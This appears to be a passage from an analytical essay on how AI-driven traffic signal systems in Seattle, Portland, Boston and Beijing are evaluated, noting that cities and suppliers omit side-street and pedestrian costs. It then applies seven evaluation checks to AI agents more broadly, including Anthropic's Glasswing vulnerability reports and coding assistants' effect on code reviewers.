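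Counting people instead of vehicles can reverse the result of an evaluation. Suppose new timing saves 4 seconds for each of 1,500 cars an hour on the main road, but delays 200 cars and 10 buses an hour on a side street by 15 seconds each. Counted by vehicle, the change saves 1.7 hours on the main road and adds 0.9 hours of delay on the side street. If each car carries one person and each bus carries 40, people on the side street lose 2.5 hours, which is more than the 1.7 hours saved on the main road.

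Before SCOOT, a few junctions on Mercer Street gave buses priority. Siemens says that SDOT delayed adding bus priority to SCOOT to test how SCOOT alone affected buses. Siemens reports that bus service was at least as good as before and more predictable, but gives no bus travel times. The claim could be true even though the signals favoured cars, because buses also gain if fewer cars get stuck in junctions that buses have to cross. Seattle Transit Blog accepted that everyone might be better off if the new timing prevented gridlock.

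### From Denny Way to the University District

The city's figures don't show the induced traffic that critics also expected to use up the drivers' gain. Packer reports that traffic in the three-hour evening peak fell from nearly 9,000 vehicles in SCOOT's first weeks to 7,673 in January 2018. Average daily traffic at Fairview Avenue rose from 37,900 vehicles in 2010 to 66,100 in 2016, but that was before SCOOT, and the city rebuilt Mercer Street as a two-way road during that period.

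The city then planned adaptive signals for Denny Way, a few blocks south. Ostrow (2018), in *Eleven Ways Adaptive Signals Frustrate, Discourage, and Endanger People Who Walk*, wrote that SDOT still wasn't measuring pedestrian delay, and that people who pressed the button sometimes didn't get a walk signal when their turn came. Ostrow also cited guidance from the National Association of City Transportation Officials, which recommends limiting adaptive control to suburbs and event venues with highly variable traffic. Mercer Street is in the middle of a city but also serves an arena, so the guidance doesn't clearly rule out adaptive signals there.

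A coalition that included The Urbanist asked for no new adaptive signals until the technology could measure and reduce pedestrian delays. Packer (2019), in *The $10 Million Plan for Adaptive Signals on Denny Way*, reports that the city went ahead anyway, but also that advocates had noticed an improvement on Mercer Street after months of adjustments. Conventional signals can evidently serve pedestrians poorly too. Before the adaptive signals arrived at Denny Way and Westlake Avenue, pedestrians got only about ten seconds of walk display and then waited 70 more.

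SDOT had tried automatic pedestrian detection at the same junction. *Pedestrian Signal Treatments* (Darrat 2017), a presentation to the city's Pedestrian Advisory Board, reports that nobody pressed the button in 39% of cycles and that 16% of the detector's calls were false. The 39% figure supports the city's argument that automatic walk displays would waste green time if nobody was waiting in those cycles, but it supports the critics if people were waiting without pressing, and the presentation doesn't separate the two cases.

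In 2021 the city largely adopted the critics' position on buttons. SDOT's *We've updated our traffic signal policy to put the safety of people* announced automatic walk displays at about two thirds of Seattle's walk signals, including every timed signal in its busiest neighbourhood centres. The policy set target and maximum cycle lengths for each type of street. It also lowered the assumed walking speed to between 2.5 and 3 feet per second. This raises the time needed for a 70-foot crossing from 20 seconds to between 23 and 28. The extra seconds help slower walkers but make it harder to keep cycles short. Seattle Bike Blog called the proposed cycle lengths a major shortcoming.

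SDOT made less progress in measuring pedestrian delay. Its *University District Transportation Technology & Safety Improvements* (2025) describes a pilot of adaptive control at six signals on 15th Avenue NE. Average vehicle travel times fell by up to 11%, and SDOT plans to consider more locations because of these results. The document gives no figure for pedestrians' waits, although SDOT had said eight years earlier that it was willing to include them.

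SDOT also installed a system at one junction to detect crowds of pedestrians and lengthen their crossing time. SDOT couldn't fully evaluate it because the signal controller couldn't run several systems at once. But SDOT says the pilot influenced its policy of showing a walk display automatically with each green light for vehicles. This solves part of the detection problem, because pedestrians get a turn whether or not the system detects them, but the system still can't detect how many are waiting.

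### Buses on Powell Boulevard

On Powell Boulevard in Portland, Oregon, buses run along the main road, so adaptive signals that favour it should help them. Figliozzi, Monsere and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of the Performance of the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System (SCATS)*, compared Route 9 buses in November 2010 and November 2011, before and after the city installed SCATS in October 2011.

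| Direction and period | Average bus trip before | Average bus trip after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastbound, evening peak | 897 seconds | 879 seconds | −18 |
| Eastbound, off-peak | 755 seconds | 739 seconds | −16 |
| Westbound, morning peak | 953 seconds | 1,070 seconds | +117 |
| Westbound, off-peak | 808 seconds | 801 seconds | −7 |

Figliozzi and colleagues conclude that SCATS did not harm bus performance, which is hard to reconcile with an increase of nearly two minutes in westbound bus travel time during the morning peak. They tested only whether trips had got faster, so their test couldn't detect a slowdown. The increase is nearly five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Traffic growth is a more plausible explanation, which the researchers couldn't rule out because they had no traffic data from 2010.

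They also adjusted for passengers and stops, and reported savings of 24 to 42 seconds in the other three periods. These figures omit a term in the same calculation that adds about 1.7 seconds per stop after SCATS was introduced, or 20 seconds on an average trip. Including it reduces the savings to between 4 and 23 seconds, close to the simple averages in the table.

Cars seemed to do better in the westbound morning peak. Between a week in early October and a week about two months later, average speeds rose by 21% near 26th Avenue and 7% near 39th Avenue. But the sensors were placed far enough from the junctions to avoid the queues, so they didn't measure the waiting that slows buses. Priority for late buses still worked under SCATS and saved about 24 seconds per trip, far less than the morning increase in trip time.

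The signals also affected the air people breathed at the kerb. Figliozzi and colleagues measured fine particles at one corner of Powell Boulevard for about two hours. Each extra second of green for through traffic on Powell was associated with 0.17% less pollution, and each extra second for the cross street with 0.27% more, probably because vehicles then queued beside the sensor. Moving 10 seconds from the cross street to Powell would cut the concentration by about 4%, but people who waited longer to cross would breathe the polluted air for longer.

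### Weighing pedestrians' delay with drivers'

Kothuri, in *Incorporating Pedestrian Considerations into Signal Timing*, simulated three Portland junctions with different numbers of vehicles and pedestrians. Pedestrians always waited less when each junction ran independently than when the signals were coordinated. An independent junction can respond sooner to somebody who presses the button because it doesn't have to keep to a cycle shared with other junctions.

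When Kothuri counted everyone's delay, independent signals were better only in low to medium traffic. In heavy traffic, coordinated signals gave a lower average delay at every pedestrian volume simulated. This partly supports favouring vehicles on a road like Mercer Street at rush hour, but not for the rest of the day. Kothuri, Koonce and colleagues (2015) turned the results into a guide to help engineers choose between independent and coordinated signals based on pedestrian and vehicle volumes.

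Kothuri also surveyed 367 pedestrians at four junctions. People were more satisfied with their wait where the walk display came up automatically than where they had to press a button.

To choose a mode in this way, a city needs to know how long pedestrians wait. Kothuri developed methods for measuring this with the signal controllers, using button presses to estimate how many people want to cross. The count misses people who don't press the button, but it is cheap and doesn't require observers to time the waits. Portland had adopted the methods by 2014, three years before Seattle switched on SCOOT.

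## Results published by cities and suppliers

In 2023 Seattle became the first city in North America to join Green Light, a free Google service that recommends new signal timings. Green Light uses the movements of phones running Google Maps, so a city needs no new sensors. The Seattle Department of Transportation's *We're reducing emissions by optimizing signal timing in partnership with Google* cites a potential to cut stops by up to 30% and carbon dioxide emissions by an estimated 10%. Both are Google's figures for participating cities in general, and the department gives no result for Seattle.

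Many people probably know AI traffic signals only from percentages like these, which usually come from press releases and short news reports. These sources rarely give enough detail to tell whether traffic improved across the whole network or only on the main road.

### Green Light's 30%

Google infers each signal's cycle and splits from where and when phones stop and start. It then looks for a timing that would reduce stops and sends it to the city's engineers, who can accept or reject it. The software never changes a signal itself, so this isn't adaptive signal control. Their review lets engineers protect people whom Google's calculation leaves out. According to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, engineers in Manchester, England, often ignored the advice because they had timed signals to help buses or keep commuters out of residential areas.

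*Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI* (Matias, 2023) announced the 30% figure when the service covered 70 junctions in 12 cities. A footnote explains that Google compared traffic before and after timing changes made in 2022 and 2023, and averaged the results from coordinated junctions. The footnote doesn't give the number of junctions in the average, the hours compared, or any results from similar junctions that kept their old timing.

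An "up to" figure gives only the best result. Suppose stops fall by 30%, 12%, 10%, 8%, 6%, 5%, 4%, 2% and 0% at nine junctions and rise by 7% at a tenth. "Up to 30%" is accurate, but the average reduction is 7%. Google's figure is harder to interpret because its footnote describes an average over several junctions, which isn't the maximum at any one of them. Perhaps coordinated junctions averaged about 30% and other kinds of change achieved less.

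Google calculates the emissions figure by feeding driving patterns into a US Department of Energy model. It treats all traffic as one type of fuel-burning vehicle, so results could be quite different on a street with many buses or electric cars. Google also estimates that stopping and starting causes about half of the emissions at junctions, so 30% fewer stops would cut them by about 15%, which makes the 10% figure look fairly cautious. But that figure isn't separate evidence that the signals work, because it depends on the same traffic data as the figure for stops. It also covers only emissions at junctions. If a fifth of a trip's emissions occur at retimed junctions, a 10% cut there is a 2% cut for the trip.

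Google Research's *Green Light* now reports the service in over 100 cities, but still gives the "early numbers" of 30% and 10%. Matias had expected the estimates to change as Google analysed more data.

The choice of junctions also affects the result. Matheus Vervloet, a Google product manager, told Scientific American that the test sites were chosen to avoid bus and bike lanes, trams and busy pedestrian crossings. This is a sensible way to try out a new tool, and it probably limited the harm to pedestrians, but it makes the 30% figure weak evidence for a street like Mercer Street. Google then recommends changes only where it expects a benefit, which is good for drivers but means the average at changed junctions is a poor forecast for the rest of the city.

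The baseline may also have made the results look better, since most of the test junctions had no adaptive control. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, tested a similar system in Birmingham, Michigan, and cut stops by as much as 30%. He told Scientific American that he doesn't place much trust in the number, because the town's previous signal timings were based on old traffic counts.

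Coordinating two signals can harm side streets less than reallocating green time, because changing only the offset, the time lag between the signals, takes no green time from any approach. But an offset that suits one direction of the main road can make the other worse. Black (2025), in *Quebec first city in Canada to use AI tech*, describes a pair of signals in Quebec City where Google suggested reducing the lag by 15 seconds. The city reported smoother trips northbound, the busiest direction, but gave no southbound result. The percentages it released as results, 30% and 10%, were Google's general figures.

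In CKPG Today's *Quebec City using artificial intelligence to manage traffic, reduce congestion* (2025), a Google spokesperson said it was "not necessarily" true that smoother traffic brings more cars, because buses also get faster. That is possible, but Google offered no counts of drivers or bus passengers to support it.

Some of Green Light's researchers have published their methods. *Quantitative Approach for Coordination, at Scale, of Signalized Intersection Pairs* (Haddad, Tur and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that gives two neighbouring junctions a common cycle and chooses the offset that minimises fuel use, travel time or both. The researchers tested it in Jakarta with a before-and-after comparison. Judging a pair of junctions is better than judging one, but a queue can still move to a third. The common cycle can also lengthen pedestrians' waits at the junction that had the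 shorter cycle before.

### Boston

Boston has published more than most cities. About five months into its partnership with Google, the City of Boston used Green Light's own measurements to report over 50% less stop-and-go traffic at two named junctions. By May 2025 the project covered 114 junctions, according to Google (2025), and the city had brought in INRIX, a traffic-analytics firm.

The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that delay at newly retimed junctions in the project's second phase fell by an average of 13.5%, and by up to 24% at some locations. Unnecessary stops fell by 20% on average. These averages are more informative than a maximum, and an outside firm, INRIX, helped to produce them. But the city's project page, *Project Green Light*, describes the evaluation as a partnership between INRIX, Google and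 Boston's own Traffic Management Center.

The 13.5% figure may well include drivers on side streets, because INRIX has a signal-analysis service that covers every movement at a junction. But Boston doesn't say which INRIX measure it used, or which dates and hours it compared. INRIX advises agencies to compare consistent periods, use several days of data and document what changed.

Axios' *One fix for Boston traffic jams?* (2025) reports the 13.5% as an average "reduction of traffic" across all 114 junctions, but Boston's release describes it as a reduction in delay at the newly retimed ones. Delay can fall while the amount of traffic stays the same or rises.

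Axios also reports that, in one change near Atlantic Avenue, engineers kept one light green for seven seconds longer and a nearby one for three seconds longer. If the cycle length stayed the same, other movements lost those seconds. The city reported 21% less "overall" delay at Atlantic Avenue and Richmond Street, which suggests that drivers there gained more time than they lost. Boston's director of emerging technology told Axios that pedestrians and cyclists would benefit too, but the city published no waiting times for them.

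An average over retimed junctions also covers only part of the city. Boston has about 900 signals. If delay were spread equally among them and the average cut of 13.5% applied to all 114 retimed junctions, the city's total delay would fall by 1.7%. The true reduction is probably larger because Green Light targets congested places, but it would be smaller if queues moved to junctions outside the 114.

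### Changes that Boston reversed

The most useful account of the project is the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, who oversaw the project as Boston's Chief of Streets, wrote it after leaving office. He reports that the city had used Green Light's recommendations at more than a quarter of its signals. Delay fell by an average of 13% at the modified junctions, but engineers reversed the changes at about a third of locations because traffic had not improved or had got worse.

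One strength of Green Light is that it measures the effect of a change within a few weeks and recommends whether to keep it, so a mistake needn't last long. *Systematic Data Driven Detection of Unintentional Changes in Traffic Light Plans* (Rottenstreich, Karliner and colleagues, 2024) shows why such checks are needed. It examined real changes in cycle length in 10 cities with more than 9,900 junctions and found that many of the changes increased delay.

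The reversals also make the average harder to interpret. Franklin-Hodge doesn't specify whether the 13% covers every change or only those Boston kept. If it covers only those kept, and the other third of locations returned to their old delay, the lasting reduction across every location tried is 8.7%. A city deciding whether to join would want the figure for every location tried.

Keeping only the successes can also make ineffective changes look effective. Suppose no change has any effect, but measured delay at each junction varies by chance between the two surveys, with a standard deviation of 10%. If engineers keep the two thirds with the best results, those junctions will show an average improvement of about 5.5%. Chance variation of this size wouldn't explain all of the 13% improvement, but it could explain part of it. Engineers could check for this by measuring the kept junctions again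 several months later, because a lucky first result wouldn't usually repeat.

Some of Boston's gains came from repairs. Franklin-Hodge says some recommendations led engineers to broken vehicle detectors or wrongly configured signal plans. Finding these faults was valuable, but the city might have found them without AI through better maintenance.

Franklin-Hodge also acknowledges that Green Light doesn't analyse whole corridors or networks, so a change that helps one junction could send queues to another with less space. He gives the example of a longer cycle near a train station, which might help drivers but would make pedestrians wait longer. Boston's engineers can refuse such a change. Their standards guarantee pedestrians at least 20 seconds to cross a 45-foot street, but this guarantee doesn't limit how long pedestrians wait to start crossing.

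Vancouver is also testing Green Light, in a pilot that began in July 2026 and runs until the end of 2027, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*. City engineers will again review each recommendation, and Google will measure the results.

### Beijing

Beijing has gone further than Boston by letting software change the signals. *"AI Traffic Police" Start Work at 62 Junctions in Chaoyang* (Beijing Daily, 2026) describes a system from the supplier Qianfang Technology that has been running since June along Chaoyang Road and in the Wangjing area. Five programs, which the company calls agents, handle coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation. One of them sends new timings to the signals automatically.

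The 25.2% reduction in stops applies to main roads after the system introduced a "dynamic green wave", a moving band of green lights that adjusts to traffic. Beijing Daily also reports that, outside peak hours, a round trip past 58 signals on Chaoyang Road now involves seven or eight stops, down from 18 or 19, a fall of about 60%. Green waves are easier to maintain in light traffic, which may explain much of the difference between the two figures.

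Neither figure includes side streets. A third figure might, because it covers delay at "main junctions", which fell by at least 15% on average and by 30% at most. Beijing Traffic Radio's *"AI Traffic Police" on Duty* (2026) omits the word "main" and seems to apply the 15% to junctions in general. Beijing Daily attributes the junction delay figures and the 25.2% to "monitoring", so it is unclear whether traffic officials or the system's own evaluation program produced them. The newspaper gives no source for the number of stops on Chaoyang Road.

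The system is designed to prevent spillback. When cars are left over at the end of a green, it coordinates the upstream signals to release traffic in batches. Drivers then wait further back, as they do under SCOOT's gating. This can help everyone if it keeps a junction clear, but an average over the main junctions could leave out some of the waiting. The Beijing News (2026), in *"AI Traffic Police" on Duty*, welcomed the system but noted that coverage was still limited and that efficiency across the wider area could be improved.

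Haidian, another district, has AI control at 19 junctions. *AI Traffic Lights Go Live at 19 Beijing Junctions* (Beijing Daily, 2026) reports that at 13 of them, in the Sidaokou area, average speed rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19%. Both figures may describe the same change, because a 21% increase in speed cuts driving time by 17%, and congestion indices often compare driving time with the time on an empty road. The article gives no speeds for the other six junctions.

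Beijing Daily contrasts the Haidian system with traditional signals whose timing stays the same all day. If Haidian's old signals used a single timing plan, separate plans for morning, midday and evening might have achieved part of the gain.

The newest results come from Amap, a Chinese navigation company that launched its "cloud-controlled traffic lights" in November. Like Google, Amap uses navigation data and sends advice to the authorities, but in real time. Beijing Daily (2026) reports in *"Cloud-Controlled Traffic Lights" Reach Nearly 100 Junctions* that average stopped time fell by 19.4%. At one junction, police changed only how green time was divided, and stopped time fell by 23.3% while traffic flow rose by 15.6%.

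Beijing Daily doesn't give the period for the 15.6% increase in flow, and what the increase means depends on that period. During a peak, it may mean that a queue that used to wait through several reds now gets through sooner. Over a whole day, nearly every car that arrives gets through under either signal timing, so the increase would mean that more cars were arriving. They might have left a slower road, which would then benefit, or their drivers might be making extra trips.

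### Which costs the figures could include

The table lists which displaced costs each figure might cover: those on minor streets, at neighbouring junctions, on other routes, to people the measurements leave out, or in later traffic.

| Result | Who measured it | Baseline | Displaced costs it could include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Light: up to 30% fewer stops | Google | Timing before the changes | Minor streets and the neighbouring signal, if Google counted stops there |
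| Boston: 13.5% less delay | INRIX, with Google and the city | Timing before the changes | Minor streets, if INRIX counted every movement |
| Chaoyang: 25.2% fewer main-road stops | Unnamed "monitoring" | Fixed-time plan | None |
| Chaoyang: at least 15% less delay at main junctions | Unnamed "monitoring" | Fixed-time plan | Minor streets, if the average covers every approach |
| Haidian: 21% higher speed | Not stated | Fixed-time plan | Minor streets and neighbouring junctions within the pilot area |
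| Amap: 19.4% less stopped time | Not stated | Mostly preset plans | Minor streets, if the average covers every approach |

None of the six gives pedestrians' waits, delay on other routes, or results after drivers have had a year to change their habits. These omissions aren't evidence that anyone was harmed. *AI Makes Traffic Lights Smarter* (People's Daily, 2026) describes Beijing signals that no longer stay red when the crossing road is empty. This kind of change can save main-road drivers time without delaying anyone else. The road studies in Florida and Missouri suggest that small side-street losses alongside larger main-road gains are also common, so either outcome is possible in Chaoyang.

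Beijing officials can measure more than vehicle speed. At a training session on traffic management in July 2026, they presented the Haidian pilot and an ordinary redesign of a junction on Changchun Street. For the Haidian pilot, *Beijing's Traffic Lights Use Large AI Models* (Beijing Daily's website, 2026) reports only that travel in the area had clearly improved. For Changchun Street, where workers widened the cycle lane and changed the left-turn signals, it reports 30% fewer crashes, 22.7% fewer traffic violations, 50% better efficiency for cyclists and others in the cycle lane, and 23% fewer complaints to the city's hotline. These figures lack dates and other details, but they cover people the AI results leave out, such as cyclists.

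### One hundred Chinese cities

The largest published claim comes from an academic study of China's 100 most congested cities. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025) report in *Big-data empowered traffic signal control could reduce urban carbon emission* (Nature Communications) that adaptive signals using large amounts of traffic data "reduced" trip times by 11% at peak hours and 8% at other times. They estimate that this would save 31.73 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That is about 3% of China's transport emissions in 2021, which Critchley (2025) puts at 996 million tonnes in *How Big Data Could Reduce Traffic Carbon Emissions*.

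The annual saving is best understood as a projection of what the signals could achieve if cities adopted them, although the word "reduced" could suggest that all 100 cities had installed them and measured the results. Ding and colleagues write that widespread adoption will require better systems for collecting and processing data, and Critchley mentions simulations in connection with the benefits across cities.

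An 11% cut in trip time is large by the standards of field studies. If a 30-minute trip includes 8 minutes of waiting at signals, an 11% cut saves 3.3 minutes, or about 40% of the waiting. By comparison, SCOOT cut delay by about 12% in its early trials against up-to-date plans, and travel time on the Florida main roads fell by about 9%. Chinese cities may have more to gain if their congestion is worse or their old timings are poorer. A whole-trip result would also be more useful than one for a single road, because it would include delay on side streets along the way.

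The carbon figure depends heavily on induced traffic, which the study's abstract doesn't mention. If better signals cut emissions per trip by 10% and drivers then make 4% more trips of the same length, total emissions fall by only 6.4%, so more than a third of the saving is lost. About 11% more trips would cancel the saving.

The OR Society's *Big Data for Smarter Traffic Signals* also changes the 11% figure, reporting a reduction of "up to 11%" in peak-hour emissions. Ding and colleagues' figure is for trip times and isn't a maximum.

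### A Google trial that counted other roads

Google has run a much stronger test of a different traffic tool. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment in 10 US cities in which Google Maps steered some drivers away from about 100 congested stretches of road per city. Over six months, Google alternated daily between the new routing and the usual routing. The new routing changed the recommended route for under 2% of observed trips.

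Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted roads. Google also measured every road that gained or lost traffic because of the change, and speeds on this much larger set rose by about 0.35%. That average includes the roads that received the diverted cars, so it reflects any slowdowns there, which a study of only the targeted roads would have missed.

The smaller percentage can still represent a larger total benefit because it covers more roads. Suppose a city has 1,000 affected stretches of road, all equally long and busy, and 100 of them were targeted. A 0.35% gain across all 1,000 is larger in total than a 2% gain on the 100, so the other 900 must also have gained on average. If the wider figure had been 0.1%, the other roads would have lost half as much in total as the targeted roads gained.

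Arora and Kreidieh suggest using the same kind of experiment for signal control. It would show effects on neighbouring streets and other routes better than any of the signal results from Boston or Beijing. It would still need a separate count of pedestrians and, like any daily switchback, would miss slow changes in drivers' habits.

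## What this means for testing other AI agents in use

Few tests of other AI agents are as complete as Google's routing trial, which included every road that gained or lost traffic. An agent is a program that acts towards a target without a person choosing each step. A company might use one to answer customer complaints and judge it by how many it closes in a day. Like corridor travel time, that figure can be accurate and still leave out the customers who had to write again and the staff who dealt with them.

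### Seven checks

The traffic evidence supports seven checks for any agent of this kind.

1. List the people whom the agent affects but nobody measures. Seattle published drivers' travel times on Mercer Street but not pedestrians' waits, and heard about the waits through complaints. The list should include possible winners too, such as the drivers on US 301 whom an evaluation of SR 70 alone would have missed.

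2. Add up gains and losses as amounts. On Route 291 in Missouri, delay rose on most side streets, but main-road drivers saved far more time than side-street drivers lost. The total also needs a check on how the losses fall, because some of Laval and Zhou's simulated signals raised average flow by leaving certain streets permanently red.

3. Give other people time to adapt before judging. In the Cottbus simulation, the inner city kept little of its early saving once drivers had changed routes, but the saving across the whole network grew.

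4. Compare the agent with a well-run alternative. Adaptive control in Champaign lost to an old plan that was already close to optimal. Elsewhere, some of the most impressive results came from replacing timing that nobody had updated for years.

5. Switch the agent off for a time. The ramp-meter shutdown in Minneapolis–St Paul revealed a safety benefit that drivers waiting on the ramps couldn't see. Each period has to be long enough that work left over from one arrangement doesn't count against the other.

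6. Test the agent when the system around it is full. Adaptive signals had little or no effect on a heavily congested grid, and the same can happen to an agent that passes work to people who are already busy.

7. Return after a year. Many agencies lacked the staff to run their adaptive signals to their full potential, and a partly broken side-street detector can make the main road look better. The alternative ages as well, so it needs another test at the same time.

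Making the list in the first check takes an afternoon, but the later checks can take months. An organisation with a small budget could start with the list and ask a few of the people on it what has changed for them.

### Software flaws that arrive faster than repairs

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Project Glasswing to find security flaws in important software. Partner companies use the models to check their own products. Anthropic also scans open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reports flaws to the maintainers, many of them volunteers, who decide what goes into each program.

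Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes a critical review by Patrick Garrity at the security firm VulnCheck. Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that maintainers had received. Poireault gives the 4,866 as almost 13% of the ledger's valid, unique findings, but the correct figure is 92%.

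The ledger belongs to a dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) publishes fuller counts:

| Stage reached by November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The count of 629 patches is nearly three times Garrity's 217. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 217 are flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied. By the larger count, maintainers have patched 12% of the flaws reported to them.

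*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the figures for May 22, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, or 6%. Maintainers have since patched a growing share of the reports, but the number of reported flaws without a patch has nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. This backlog grows because reports arrive faster than patches, just as a queue grows on a side street above 100% saturation because cars arrive faster than the signal can clear them.

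Some of this backlog is only delay, because maintainers have had little time to work on reports from October and patches take a long time to create, which is why Anthropic calls them a lagging indicator. The totals also changed in November, when Anthropic found many duplicates among the reported findings and stopped counting them, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

### What the maintainers' share of the work looks like

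The dashboard's "true positive rate" of 94.2% is the figure most like corridor travel time. It is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed as real. The firms had reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws, and a finding counts as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Anthropic describes the rate as only one proxy for impact and considers patches more reliable.

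Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, without the firms' independent check. Some maintainers had asked for these reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that human capacity to validate findings is the bottleneck. The new service, OSS Scanner, lets projects choose to receive reports before anyone has reviewed them, so the reports arrive sooner but maintainers must check them.

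The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the results for 34 of them: 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, six described real but low-severity ones, and nine had not yet been assessed. This is far from 94.2%, but curl is only one project, and a report that doesn't describe a vulnerability may still describe an ordinary bug worth fixing.

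Nobody has published how many hours maintainers spend checking these reports. If each acknowledged report took two hours to check, which is a rough guess, the total would be 7,270 hours, or about 12 hours per patch so far, not counting the time to write the patch. That could be worthwhile for a flaw that would let a stranger take over a bank's server, but a poor use of a volunteer's time for one that crashes an obscure feature. Severity ratings should help distinguish the two, but Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

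People not covered by the ledger have probably benefited. Partner companies fix flaws in their own products without listing them there. Anthropic reported in its first update on the project that a release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual. Garrity's count excludes these fixes. VulnCheck also sells data on vulnerabilities, so both sides have a stake in this dispute.

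Maintainers have started to adapt. According to Cornelißen, curl now accepts low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues, because so many reports are arriving from all sources. This may save its maintainers time, but it also lets attackers read about those flaws as soon as the maintainers do.

Cornelißen's own flaw-finding project suggests an alternative. It checks each finding and attaches reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 96 of them, or 80%. Anthropic's rate is 12%, but that amounts to 629 repairs, and nobody knows whether Cornelißen's rate would hold at fifty times the volume. A fair comparison would give both methods similar projects and the same number of hours of maintainers' time, then count the serious flaws repaired.

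Switching the agent off is harder here than on a road, because attackers would keep searching for flaws. Anthropic could instead admit projects to OSS Scanner in random order and compare those already enrolled with those still waiting. Enrolling one project could affect others, since projects share code and maintainers, but the comparison would still show whether enrolled projects repair a larger number of serious flaws in total or just set other work aside.

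Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and says the service is for those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This resembles SCOOT's gating, but the flaws held back remain in the software. The first full year ends in April 2027, and a check then should also measure how many users have installed the patches, which the dashboard can't show.

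### The value of knowing about a flaw

One reply to Garrity is that finding flaws is useful even before anyone repairs them. Maintainers who know about flaws can warn users, switch off the affected features, or repair the worst flaws first. If attackers are likely to find a flaw anyway, maintainers are better off knowing about it early.

Attackers are becoming more likely to find an undisclosed flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that separate searches increasingly turn up the same bug, and that we can no longer expect a flaw to stay private for 90 days. Garrity's comparison of two ledger updates found that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November. This is less direct evidence, because Anthropic uses that label for a second copy of its own finding, so most of the increase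 comes from repeated work inside the project rather than rediscovery by outsiders.

When others often rediscover the same flaws, the case for telling maintainers, rather than keeping a large stock of findings that only Anthropic knows about, gets stronger. In an earlier review, VulnCheck asked how many of those flaws attackers would find and use before Anthropic got to them. Listing a flaw among 37,966 candidates does not protect a program's users until someone who can act on it hears about it.

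So far VulnCheck has linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that the findings are not very dangerous. It could equally mean that maintainers fixed the dangerous ones in time, and we can't tell from the count which explanation is right.

Anthropic is responding by shortening its deadlines. For flaws reported from January 2027, it will publish details after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days otherwise, instead of 90. Suppose a maintainer can repair five flaws a month and receives 20 serious ones at once. The maintainer would patch 15 before publication under the old deadline, but only 5 under the new one. Users would learn of the flaws two months earlier, but so would any attackers who hadn't already found them.

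Anthropic accepts that the change may put more pressure on maintainers. It plans to supply a patch or workaround where possible, agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project, and negotiate longer deadlines for software that is slow to update. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed. If the supplied patches are good, the maintainer in the example might repair all 20 flaws in a month, and the change would then reduce the total work instead of just moving it. Comparing the time maintainers spend per repaired flaw before and after January would show whether work was saved or only moved.

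### Coding assistants and the people who review their code

Software teams face a similar question when they use AI to help write code. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examined open-source projects after GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, was introduced. Output rose, mainly because less experienced contributors wrote more. Core developers, who know the projects best, reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less original code.

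The added work fell on the people who are hardest to replace, and the code written with Copilot needed more rework. A manager who counted only total output would have missed both problems and called this a success, though that judgment might still have been right. The study is observational, so other changes in those projects could explain part of the result.

It also concerns an assistant that people used while writing code, whereas current agents can write and test a whole change by themselves. These agents may send reviewers far more code, or may do much of the reviewing. A company could find out which is happening by recording reviewers' hours, rework and faults found later, alongside the number of changes completed.

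### Where the comparison with traffic fails

Not every gain from an agent involves a hidden loss for someone else. Green time within a signal cycle is fixed, so giving one direction more leaves less for the others. But an agent that repairs a flaw in a shared software library can protect millions of people without making anyone worse off.

The people who must check the agent's work have a fixed amount of time for it, at least for a few months. When the number of reports doubles, maintainers can't double the evenings they spend reviewing them. Displaced costs are therefore more likely where a small group has to check an agent's output, and less likely where anyone can check it easily or nobody needs to.

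Delay also has a common unit, so an evaluator can put ten seconds lost by a pedestrian and ten seconds gained by a driver in the same table, even though they may not matter equally. A maintainer's lost weekend and a prevented break-in have no common unit. Converting both into money helps a little, but the result can depend heavily on one uncertain item, as the Florida benefit-cost ratio depended on crashes.

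It may be easier to ask how large the loss would have to be to cancel the gain, as with the number of crossings on Mercer Street. At an assumed $100 an hour, 12 hours of checking per patch costs $1,200, so the checking would be worthwhile if the average patch prevented more than that in damage. This doesn't settle who should bear the cost, since the volunteers who do the checking would seldom have suffered the damage themselves.

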